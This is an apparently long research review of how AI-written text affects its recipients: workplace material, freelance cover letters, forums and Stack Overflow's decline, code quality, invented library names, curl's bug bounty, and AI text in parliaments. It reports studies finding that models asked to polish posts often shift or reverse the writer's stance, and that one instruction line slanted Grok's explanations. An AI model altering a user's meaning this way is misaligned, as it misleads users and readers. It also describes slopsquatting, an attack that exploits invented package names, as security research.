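A staff survey at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, covered any material from colleagues that respondents suspected was AI-generated, whether good or bad. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) report that 55% of the 299 respondents had handled such material, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among others. Technical staff in the same survey said that coding agents, AI programs that write and change code, saved them a median of 10 hours a week.

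The time colleagues lose to AI-generated material therefore looks much smaller than the time saved, at least at this company. But both figures are self-reported, and respondents could only guess which material came from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them faster. Timing people as they handle comparable documents written with and without AI would give a more reliable answer.

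Disclosure may not solve this problem for recipients. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the reader. One objected to colleagues who label a document AI-generated and ask the recipient to verify it, since this hands over the checking as well. Another 76 treated stock formatting and phrasing as signs that nobody had reviewed the text. These workers were far more suspicious than Zhu and Molnar's participants, perhaps because they knew their colleagues' usual writing or were already thinking about AI.

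### Cover letters as signals

Employers on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, choose among workers who each send a price and a short letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs there and used a language model to score how well each letter was tailored to the job. Before chatbots became common, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored letters, because the workers who wrote them had generally made more effort, and that effort predicted whether they would complete the job successfully.

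After chatbots spread, employers valued tailored application letters much less, and tailoring no longer predicted whether an applicant would complete the job successfully. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, applicants tended to put less effort into the better-tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal completely by building a model of the market from data gathered before chatbots and simulating hiring without letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without letters, workers compete mainly on price, and higher-ability workers tend to charge more. Average wages fell by 5%. The researchers inferred ability from workers' prices and effort.

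Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data on more than 5 million applications to examine what happened when the site introduced its AI tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap between the important words in a letter and those in the job post. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so they compared changes in these workers' letters and results with the changes for other workers. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool.

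Before the launch, workers whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored were about 0.5 percentage points more likely to get a callback, meaning contact from the employer. Afterward, this advantage fell by 52%, to about 0.24 points. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some writers in the second group may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers apparently began to discount good letters in general, including those people wrote themselves.

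Employers gave more weight to reputation scores, which are based on past reviews. The link between these scores and callbacks grew by 22%. This may make it harder for capable newcomers to get started, since a careful letter used to be one of the few ways to stand out without reviews.

Access to the tool made letters 19% more tailored on average, but raised the chance of a callback by only about 5%, from 7.4% to 7.8%. The callback gain is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that the two groups of workers would otherwise have followed the same trend. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. That doesn't rule out the simulated shift toward less able workers, because the same number of jobs could have gone to different people.

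Most users submitted the tool's letters with little or no editing. Those who spent longer on them received more job offers, even when the researchers compared letters by the same worker. However, people may spend more time on applications for jobs that suit them.

### Clearer messages and people who struggle to write

Recipients can benefit when a sender gets help from AI. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) cites experiments on professional writing in which AI made people faster and improved their texts on average. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment at 66 firms, in which workers with an AI tool saved about two hours a week on email.

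Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study of job seekers who used a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. The tool improved their chances of getting work, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Apparently, errors in those applications had led employers to overlook good workers. On Freelancer.com, too, the AI tool increased tailoring most for people who had previously written the most generic letters.

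The benefit may be larger for someone writing in a second language. In Röttger's main study, AI made writers much more likely to pass as native speakers, which could protect them from a reader's prejudice. On average, though, writers disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their background. Readers may also penalize writers less when they admit to only limited help. Zhu and Molnar cite a study of apologies in which the penalty for AI use was smaller when AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar.

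A clear letter may also help people who complain to a bank or a government agency. The amount of AI text that Liang and colleagues found in American consumer complaints suggests that many people want such help, but it doesn't show whether they got better results.

The people who most need help with writing don't necessarily use chatbots the most. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, participants with household incomes above $100,000 had used chatbots for messages on an average of 2.8 of the past 14 days, compared with 1.9 for those below $50,000.

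## Forums and social networks: how small edits add up

An answer on a public forum can reach thousands of readers over many years, whereas an email usually goes to one person. People on forums also respond to one another, so a chatbot's change to one post can affect what others think and write.

### How much AI text is on these sites

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran an AI-text detector on about 2.4 million texts from three sites. On Medium, a blogging site, the share of flagged articles rose from 1.8% in January 2022 to 37.0% in October 2024. On Quora, a question-and-answer site, the share of flagged answers rose from 2.1% to 39.0%. On Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, the share of flagged comments rose only from 1.3% to 2.5% by July 2024.

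The detector wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of older human texts from these sites. Such errors hardly affect the figures for Medium and Quora, but they could account for more than half of the flagged Reddit comments. The researchers trained the detector on model-written texts and on human posts that models had polished, so the figures include some edited text. Medium authors with no more than a thousand followers had the highest flagged share, at 54% on average. Flagged articles got fewer likes and comments, so AI text probably makes up less than 37% of what people read on Medium.

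Other studies also found little AI text on Reddit. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that GPTZero flagged fewer than 1% of 3,000 longer comments from political forums. Perhaps few people used chatbots there, but moderators may also have removed AI comments, or GPTZero may have missed them.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares communities that give advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with hobby communities such as knitting. Between 2021–2022 and 2024–2025, the share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. Comments showed no such difference. The comparison would not reveal AI text that had spread equally in both kinds of community.

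*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites analyses using GPTZero suggesting that more than 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated. The share of all articles must be much smaller, since most are older.

### The rules on Wikipedia and elsewhere

In March 2026, volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia voted 40 to 2 to prohibit using language models to generate or rewrite articles, as Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* reports. The previous guideline had covered only new articles that a model wrote from scratch, according to Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that a growing number of reports about AI use was overwhelming editors. The German Wikipedia had already adopted a broad ban in February, with a majority of almost two-thirds,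 according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

English Wikipedia still lets editors ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as they review them and the model adds no content. That condition will be hard to enforce because other editors see the finished text but not the draft.

Reddit's moderators and administrators introduced rules on AI content soon after ChatGPT's release, according to *Machines in the Crowd?*. Moderators on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, held a strike over the site's policy on AI-generated content that ended in August 2023.

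### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow now has a more basic problem, because programmers have almost stopped asking questions there. An early study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that activity fell by 25% after ChatGPT's release, relative to a set of other websites. The decline has since gone much further. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals from the site's public database:

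| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

Users asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026). Counts for recent months differ between sources. For June 2026, PPC Land gives 1,076 questions and Cornelißen gives 1,705. The true decline is probably steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

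The decline began before ChatGPT. Many newcomers found the site unwelcoming, and in one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met obstacles such as closure, no replies or unexplained downvotes. But if questions had kept falling at the 2020 to 2022 rate, users would still have asked about 820,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. Programmers' move to AI tools fits the size and timing of this further drop better than any other explanation.

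The same didn't happen on Reddit, at least at first. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the number of posts in 26 advice communities and 90 hobby communities in the six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a decline of more than 3.4%. They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found differences as large as those earlier studies had attributed to ChatGPT. For example, posts in communities for casual questions fell by 18% after the release, but these communities had already been shrinking at about that rate.

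This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 25% for Stack Overflow, since the site may already have been declining relative to the comparison websites, but it can't explain a fall of about 99%. Six months of Reddit data also don't show whether people still asked as many questions in 2026, when chatbots were better and far more people used them.

### What readers lose when questions become private

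Programmers can still read roughly 24 million old questions and 36 million answers on Stack Overflow. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community, who argues that the knowledge hasn't disappeared but people now access it differently. The number of new questions doesn't measure how many people read the archive or get its contents through a chatbot.

A question-and-answer site's archive is less useful for software released after most people stopped posting there. When someone asks about a new error on a public site, others can correct the answer, and the next person with the same error can find it. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer in a private conversation, nobody else sees the mistake. The person who asked may get help faster, but people who rely on a search engine find fewer recent answers.

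Early signs suggested that chatbots would take over routine questions and leave people to discuss unusual ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an analysis of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Around ChatGPT's release, questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. By September 2026, the whole site was getting fewer than 1,672 questions a month, so the gain can't have lasted.

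### When a polished post takes a different side

Many people use AI only to polish what they post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes the opinion a post expresses. They gave nine language models human-written tweets to improve and short arguments to turn into posts, on 13 contested topics in total. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

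The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) with a set of five classifiers, which compared it with human texts whose stance was known. They started with texts that the classifiers had placed on the correct side. The model's version often kept the same stance but became more one-sided. In one tweet, the writer joked that wanting a better world apparently made them ugly. The model's version called the writer "unapologetically beautiful", and the score for support of feminism rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

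Some edits reversed a post's position. For example, a sarcastic tweet about melting ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, became an appeal for climate action. The table shows how often this happened with Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from arguments turned into posts, and the others come from tweets edited to improve them.

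| Topic | Gemma: against to in favor | Gemma: in favor to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favor | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favor to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
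| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Gemma switched far more posts than GPT-5.6 Luna, but on most topics their edits shifted posts in the same direction. That direction didn't always match the view a model gave when asked. For example, both models wrote favorably about atheism, but their edits tended to make posts less favorable to it. A test of a model's stated opinions could therefore miss the bias in its editing.

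The classifiers may exaggerate some of these changes. Their scores measure how confidently they can place a text on one side, not how strong the opinion is. For example, one tweet's author was scared of becoming a vicar because people kept asking about it. The model's version makes much the same point, but its score on atheism fell from 0.23 to 0.06. If human opponents of feminism often write angrily, removing the insults alone could also make a post look more supportive. As a check, the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, and the scores moved in the expected directions. This shows that the classifiers respond to real changes in stance, but human readers would have to confirm how large the changes are.

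Tsirtsis and colleagues left posts that switched sides out of their main analysis because users would be unlikely to publish them. Users may well publish subtler changes. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, people edited less than a quarter of the AI paragraphs they received. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an assistant that the researchers had told to take a side. The participants didn't notice its influence and felt in full control because they could always change the text.

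### How repeated edits could shift opinion

To study what happens when many people use the same tool, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, people form a new opinion from the one they started with and the posts they see:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, again between 0 and 1. The number λᵢ is the person's stubbornness, or the weight of their starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j on person i, and each person's incoming influences add up to 1. The function f describes what the AI does to an opinion on its way from writer to reader. In the simplest version,

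f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion toward which the AI pulls every post, and m is the weight of the writer's own opinion. The effect is the same as if everyone had one more friend, who always posts the opinion ν.

Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0.4, slightly against a proposal, with a stubbornness of 0.2. The AI shifts each post slightly (m = 0.9) toward full support (ν = 1). A single edit turns 0.4 into 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46, a shift of 0.06.

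Readers put a weight of 0.8 on what they see, so after the first round their opinion is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.46, or 0.448. They then write posts from 0.448, and the AI raises those to about 0.503. After the second round, opinion stands at about 0.483. The first round added 0.048, and each later round adds 72% (0.8 × 0.9) of what the previous one added. The total approaches 0.048/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.17, which takes the group from 0.4 to 0.57 and from mild opposition to mild support. In general, the long-run shift equals the effect of one edit multiplied by

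(1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

which is about 2.9 here. The same formula gives the shift in the average when people start with different opinions, provided that they are equally stubborn and equally influential overall.

The multiplier depends heavily on stubbornness. If λ is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the long-run shift is about 0.055, slightly less than a single edit.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. They replaced the simple formula for f with the changes they had measured in Gemma's edits, and had a fixed share of users run every post through the model. In one setting, 40% of users started out in favor of abortion. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the opposing side, but it became more favorable when a larger share of users used Gemma.

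When the researchers varied stubbornness and the starting split, with 60% of users using Gemma, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. Price (2026), in *AI writing tools don’t always preserve meaning*, gives 9.2, apparently from an earlier version of the study. A high multiple can still mean a small shift. If a single edit moved opinions by 0.005 on average, 8.9 times that would be less than 0.05.

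### An instruction that changed X's explanations

AI can also explain posts to their readers. On X, formerly Twitter, users can press "Explain this post" to get background from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature using X's published instructions and applied it to 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. They collected 1,170 statements from Grok and had another model classify each as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

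Grok's statements about pro-choice posts supported the post 35% of the time and opposed it 10% of the time, while most of its statements about pro-life posts supported the post and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated statements about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (range 9 to 38 points).

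They then removed the instructions one at a time. Most of the gap came from a line that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). Without that line, the remaining bias was not statistically significant, although 78 posts are too few to rule out a small one. The posts also dated from 2016 and covered a single topic. The experiment still shows that a platform can change the slant of its explanations with one sentence that most users will never read.

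### What the simulation leaves out

The result depends heavily on how many people use the tool. The simulation's largest multiple assumes that 60% of users run every post through the same model, while studies of Reddit found AI text in only a few percent of posts or comments. If 5% of people used the tool in the worked example, the long-run shift would be about 0.012 instead of 0.17. But detectors miss light edits, and a site with a built-in rewriting button could have many more people using AI than Reddit's figures suggest.

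The simulation also gives every AI user the same bias. Most of the tested models leaned in similar directions, but Grok's explanations favored the pro-life side while Gemma's edits favored the pro-choice side. On a network where people use both, these effects would partly cancel out.

In the main simulation, each person's stubbornness stays fixed. The researchers also tried a version in which people become less stubborn when their friends' posts differ from their starting opinion, and less likely to use AI when they hold strong views. They didn't include people who become more stubborn when they meet disagreement, or who discount a post because it sounds like a chatbot. Both reactions would weaken the effect. Experiments with emails and political paragraphs suggest that readers seldom suspect AI unless prompted, but regular readers of a forum may learn to recognize AI's style.

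The model may also understate the effect because it includes the AI's influence on what other people see but not on the writer's own opinion. Bhat and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with an opinionated assistant later moved toward its view.

A platform could test the prediction by giving a rewriting tool to some groups of closely connected users and not to others. Researchers would need to survey people privately before and several months after, because edited posts would show a shift even if nobody had changed their mind. The most informative answers would come from people who never use the tool but have many friends who do. If their opinions moved toward the tool's bias, and the change grew larger than the effect of reading one edited post, that would support the model. If their opinions didn't move, or the change soon faded, the claim of amplification would be wrong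 for that platform. The trial would have to be very large to detect shifts as small as 0.01.

For more than two years, the professional network LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, then withdrew it in 2026. The model predicts that any shift in opinion the tool caused should now gradually reverse, since people's starting opinions keep pulling them back. Surveys could look for this reversal, but researchers would need to run the same comparison on earlier dates, as Ibrahim and Zaki did, to check that opinions weren't already moving that way.

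## Code: errors that reach the users of software

Code can harm people who never see it, unlike a forum post, which can influence people only if they come across its ideas. A developer asks a model for a function and saves it in a repository, which holds a project's code and history. Each saved change is a commit. On GitHub, a developer or a coding agent can propose commits to a project in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. If the project is a library, which is code that other programs reuse, an error can spread to all those programs and their users.

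*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites. The agent Devin added a line that used a variable called "cache" without defining it, so any program that ran the line would crash. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Until then, a company whose product ran the line could have passed the crash on to its customers.

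Several checks could have stopped this error. Standard code checkers flag undefined variables without running the program, and a test of the function would have crashed. A reviewer might have noticed the mistake. After the release, a company could have caught it by testing its product with the new version before switching. Many companies also check the libraries they use against public lists of vulnerabilities, but that finds only security flaws somebody has already reported.

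Much of the code that agents write is not reviewed by a second person. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a commercial index, sampled 268 merged pull requests by agents from July and August 2026, leaving out small personal projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The developer who gave the agent its task may have read the rest. The index has no comparable figure for pull requests written by people.

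Errors already in a project's code can also spread to new code. Coding agents read existing code before adding to it, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that they may copy its security flaws. It cites a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work.

### How much public code models write

Watermarks don't help much in measuring this, because a model has few free choices of token when it writes code. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written Python functions from human-written ones. The human examples came mostly from 2018. To make the AI examples, one model described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description, so the AI and human functions did the same tasks. In tests, the classifier rated a random AI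 function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one about 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on newer models and on code from real conversations.

A study of 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024 found that by the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' new Python functions, compared with 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced developers used it for 27%.

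Other researchers look for marks that coding agents leave in a project's history. An agent may commit under its own account or add a line naming itself as co-author. Some projects also contain a file of instructions for agents. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched for marked commits in 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used libraries. The share of marked commits rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for any trace of an agent in about 12,800 projects started after August 2025.

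| Source | What it counts | Latest data | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti et al. | Python functions by American developers | End of 2024 | 29% |
| Robbes and colleagues | New GitHub projects with any trace of an agent | April 2026 | 72–76% |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Commits to widely used libraries | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| Amplifying | New public pull requests with an agent's mark | November 2026 | 17.8% |

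The classifier's 29% is much higher than the 5.3% for marked commits, even though the 29% figure is 19 months older. One reason is that many uses of AI leave no mark. If a developer pastes code from a chatbot or accepts a suggestion in an editor, the commit usually carries only the developer's name.

Even code marked as an AI agent's work is easy to miss. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found 850,157 commits by the agent Claude Code, but a search for its account name alone would have found 3.3% of them. They could find only 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex, although it had opened 814,522 pull requests in another dataset. Projects often combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name.

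The measured rate also depends on which projects are searched. The same two kinds of mark appeared on 0.54% of commits in fifteen large projects and 3.57% in the wider set of important libraries. Among projects from before September 2025, Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in only 26% to 33%.

The units also differ. A marked commit counts once whether it changes one line or ten thousand, and a person may have written most of it. The classifier estimates whether a person or AI wrote each function, but it can mistake a change in human coding style for AI use. Daniotti et al. added some human-written functions from 2022 and 2024 to reduce this risk.

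Signatures can also give a false picture of trends. In Amplifying's latest figures, weekly pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent fell 99% in four weeks, and those by Google's Jules dropped to nine a week. It seems more likely that the signatures changed than that nearly everyone stopped using both products at once.

### Is AI code more error-prone?

Liu and colleagues ran automatic checks on the code before and after 302,579 commits with an AI signature. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems remained in the latest version. Most of the problems (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never affect a user. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. The study has no human baseline, so these figures don't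 show whether people would have done better.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human code in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They collected 36,855 pieces of code, such as functions, that came with a comment crediting a model. They matched each with one or two pieces of similar length from the same project, written before AI first appeared there. An automatic checker raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. Much of the gap comes from alerts about unused or ineffective code. Without the two main categories of such alerts, the rates would be roughly 5.6 and 6.6. High-risk alerts were about equally common, at 0.51 and 0.52 per 1,000 lines.

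The averages combine languages with different results. High-risk alerts were more common in AI code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and less common in C++, Java and Python. Files with AI code needed more changes over the following 90 days. Developers who label AI code may check it more carefully than those who don't, which would make AI code look better than it usually is.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) reports a less favorable result from over 500,000 samples of Python and Java. Code from three models was simpler than human code but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. These models are older, and the samples came straight from them, whereas Mao and colleagues studied code that developers had chosen to keep and often edited. Both results can be true if developers reject or repair many of the worst outputs.

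AI coding agents now write whole changes to software. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people from the same Python projects and periods. They traced later bug fixes to the commits that had apparently caused the bugs. Agents' pull requests contained such commits slightly less often, but most of the differences could be due to chance. Agents also tended to get narrow, well-defined tasks, in which anyone would make fewer mistakes.

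Khosravani and Mockus found a much larger advantage. When a person fixed a bug, the previous change to the same file came from Claude Code only a third as often as expected from its share of commits. However, they counted only fixes by people. In the same projects, 55% of Claude Code's commits mentioned fixing something, compared with 42% of human ones, so agents may have repaired many of their own errors. Many human fixes may also predate a project's use of Claude Code, which would lower the ratio further.

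The comparisons of merged code give little reason to think that AI code has far more bugs per line than human code. Users could still encounter more errors if AI leads developers to release more code. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-introduced defects lasted longer and spread to more projects where review was shallow. The researchers identified AI code with a detector they had tested on human code from 2008 to 2010, so it may sometimes mistake modern human code for AI code.

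### Libraries that don't exist

A model can also recommend a library that doesn't exist. Developers install libraries by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Trying to install an invented library usually produces an error message. But almost anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker could register the invented one and use it to distribute harmful code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A developer who follows the model's recommendation would then install the attacker's code and might include it in a product.

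Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models mention software libraries that don't exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models available in 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the test with five leading models from 2026 and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of the libraries they mentioned didn't exist, about the same rate as the best commercial models in 2024. An earlier version of the study gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because it had counted some real libraries as invented.

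All five models invented 104 of the same names. This makes the risk greater than if each model made random mistakes, because someone who registered one of these names could reach users of several products. Few people seem to have taken advantage of this so far. Only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and a registration doesn't prove bad intent. Names on a list that had accidentally become public were no more likely to be registered.

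Checking that a library exists is not enough protection. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's computer and found that half of the wrong library names they produced already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. The models made few such mistakes on routine tasks and more when the request was misleading. A company can reduce the risk by allowing only vetted libraries.

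### The work that falls on maintainers

Volunteers maintain many of the libraries that companies use, and AI has made it easy to send them reports and code. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. It used to pay bounties for reports of security flaws. A false report takes its sender little effort if a chatbot writes it, but the maintainers still have to investigate the supposed flaw. In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

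Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had already tried stricter rules. LWN reports that he first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four did, people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended the bounty at the end of January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project still accepts valid reports. Ending the payments removes a reason to send false reports, but it also removes a reward for finding real flaws.

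Unwanted code takes time to assess as well. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers rejected about 23% of 9,428 pull requests from agents. They rejected 10% of those from Codex and 62% of those from Devin, though people may have given the two agents different tasks. Merged pull requests from agents received an average of 2.24 comments, compared with 1.54 for those from humans. The median was one comment for both, so a few difficult cases probably caused most of the extra discussion. These averages leave out the time maintainers spent on rejected pull requests.

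### Defects found and fixed

AI also helps find real flaws. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Each fix benefits everyone who installs the new version, including people who have never used a chatbot. Handling good reports is still work for the maintainers, but it makes the program safer.

AI can also help repair its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe a network tool in which Copilot wrote a system command that could have let an attacker run other commands. A developer later removed the risk with Copilot's help. Daniotti et al. estimate that using AI for 29% of code raised developers' commits by 3.6%. The gain was 6.2% for experienced developers, while those early in their careers showed no clear gain.

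Evidence that AI speeds up security patches is weaker. GitHub publishes security advisories that list the affected versions of a program and often link to the commit that fixed the flaw. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches those commits for signs of coding agents. Such signs suggest that an agent helped, but the patch might have arrived just as soon without the agent. A better test would compare the time from report to fix for similar flaws, with and without an agent. Even a fast patch protects people only once they install it, and if the flaw is in a library inside a company's product, users have to wait for the company to update the library.

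## Policy documents, parliaments and courts

People can't opt out of a court order the way they can stop using a faulty app. A tenant who loses in housing court has to leave, even if a chatbot drafted the ruling. Government reports don't bind anyone directly, but officials use them to decide who gets a benefit or which medicines to scrutinize, and the people affected may never read them. Journalists, lawyers and campaigners also quote official text as a reliable source, so its errors can spread further than those in a private letter.

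### AI text in two parliaments

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,209 written statements to the British parliament, mostly from ministers, and 13,565 motions by members of the Swedish parliament. The texts date from 2021 to April 2026.

To train a detector, the researchers took 1,400 older texts in each language and had Gemini or GPT-5 mini write new versions from short summaries, much as an aide might ask a chatbot to turn a few key points into a statement. The detector gives each word and pair of words a weight, positive if AI texts use it more and negative if human texts do. It adds up the weights and flags any text with a total of zero or more.

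This shows which words led to a flag. In one AI passage, replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK", which human writers prefer, lowered the total from 13.6 to 8.8. Replacing several more words lowered it to 2.9, which was still enough for a flag.

The researchers judged each text as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph. With the second method, they counted a text if at least one paragraph clearly looked AI-written.

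| Year (in Sweden, session ending that year) | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.5% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.4% | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.1% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The first figure in each column is the false-positive rate, because those texts predate ChatGPT. For whole texts, this is one wrongly flagged text per country. The British paragraph figure rose to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so chance or a change in topics may also explain a little of the later rise, but hardly all of it. The British whole-text figure for 2026 is uncertain because, judging by the number of statements in earlier years, it probably represents fewer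 than ten texts.

Suvanto and colleagues don't estimate how much of each text a model wrote, and they warn against comparing the two countries because the detector may work better in one language than in the other. They searched all the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found no disclosure of AI use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organization of parliaments, recommends labeling AI-assisted documents with the tool and version. The researchers call the lack of disclosure an "egregious violation" of such guidelines, though the guidelines are not binding.

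### Government documents in the United States and China

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, dated 2021 and January 2024 to April 2026. Pangram splits each document into passages and reports what share of the document looks AI-written. The average share was close to zero for every source in 2021. By 2026 it was 5% across the American sources (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) and 7% across the Chinese ones (2% to 12%). Only four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI text.

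*Military Review*, an army journal of essays, had the highest share among the American sources, at 10%. The detector found no sign of AI text in documents about AI from the Federal Register, where agencies publish rules and notices. In China, the share was 13% for the internet regulator and 11% for the science ministry. The regulator's website mixes binding rules with news and commentary, and the high-scoring example that Atkinson and O'Bryan print is a commentary, so the 13% figure doesn't show that a model drafted any rule.

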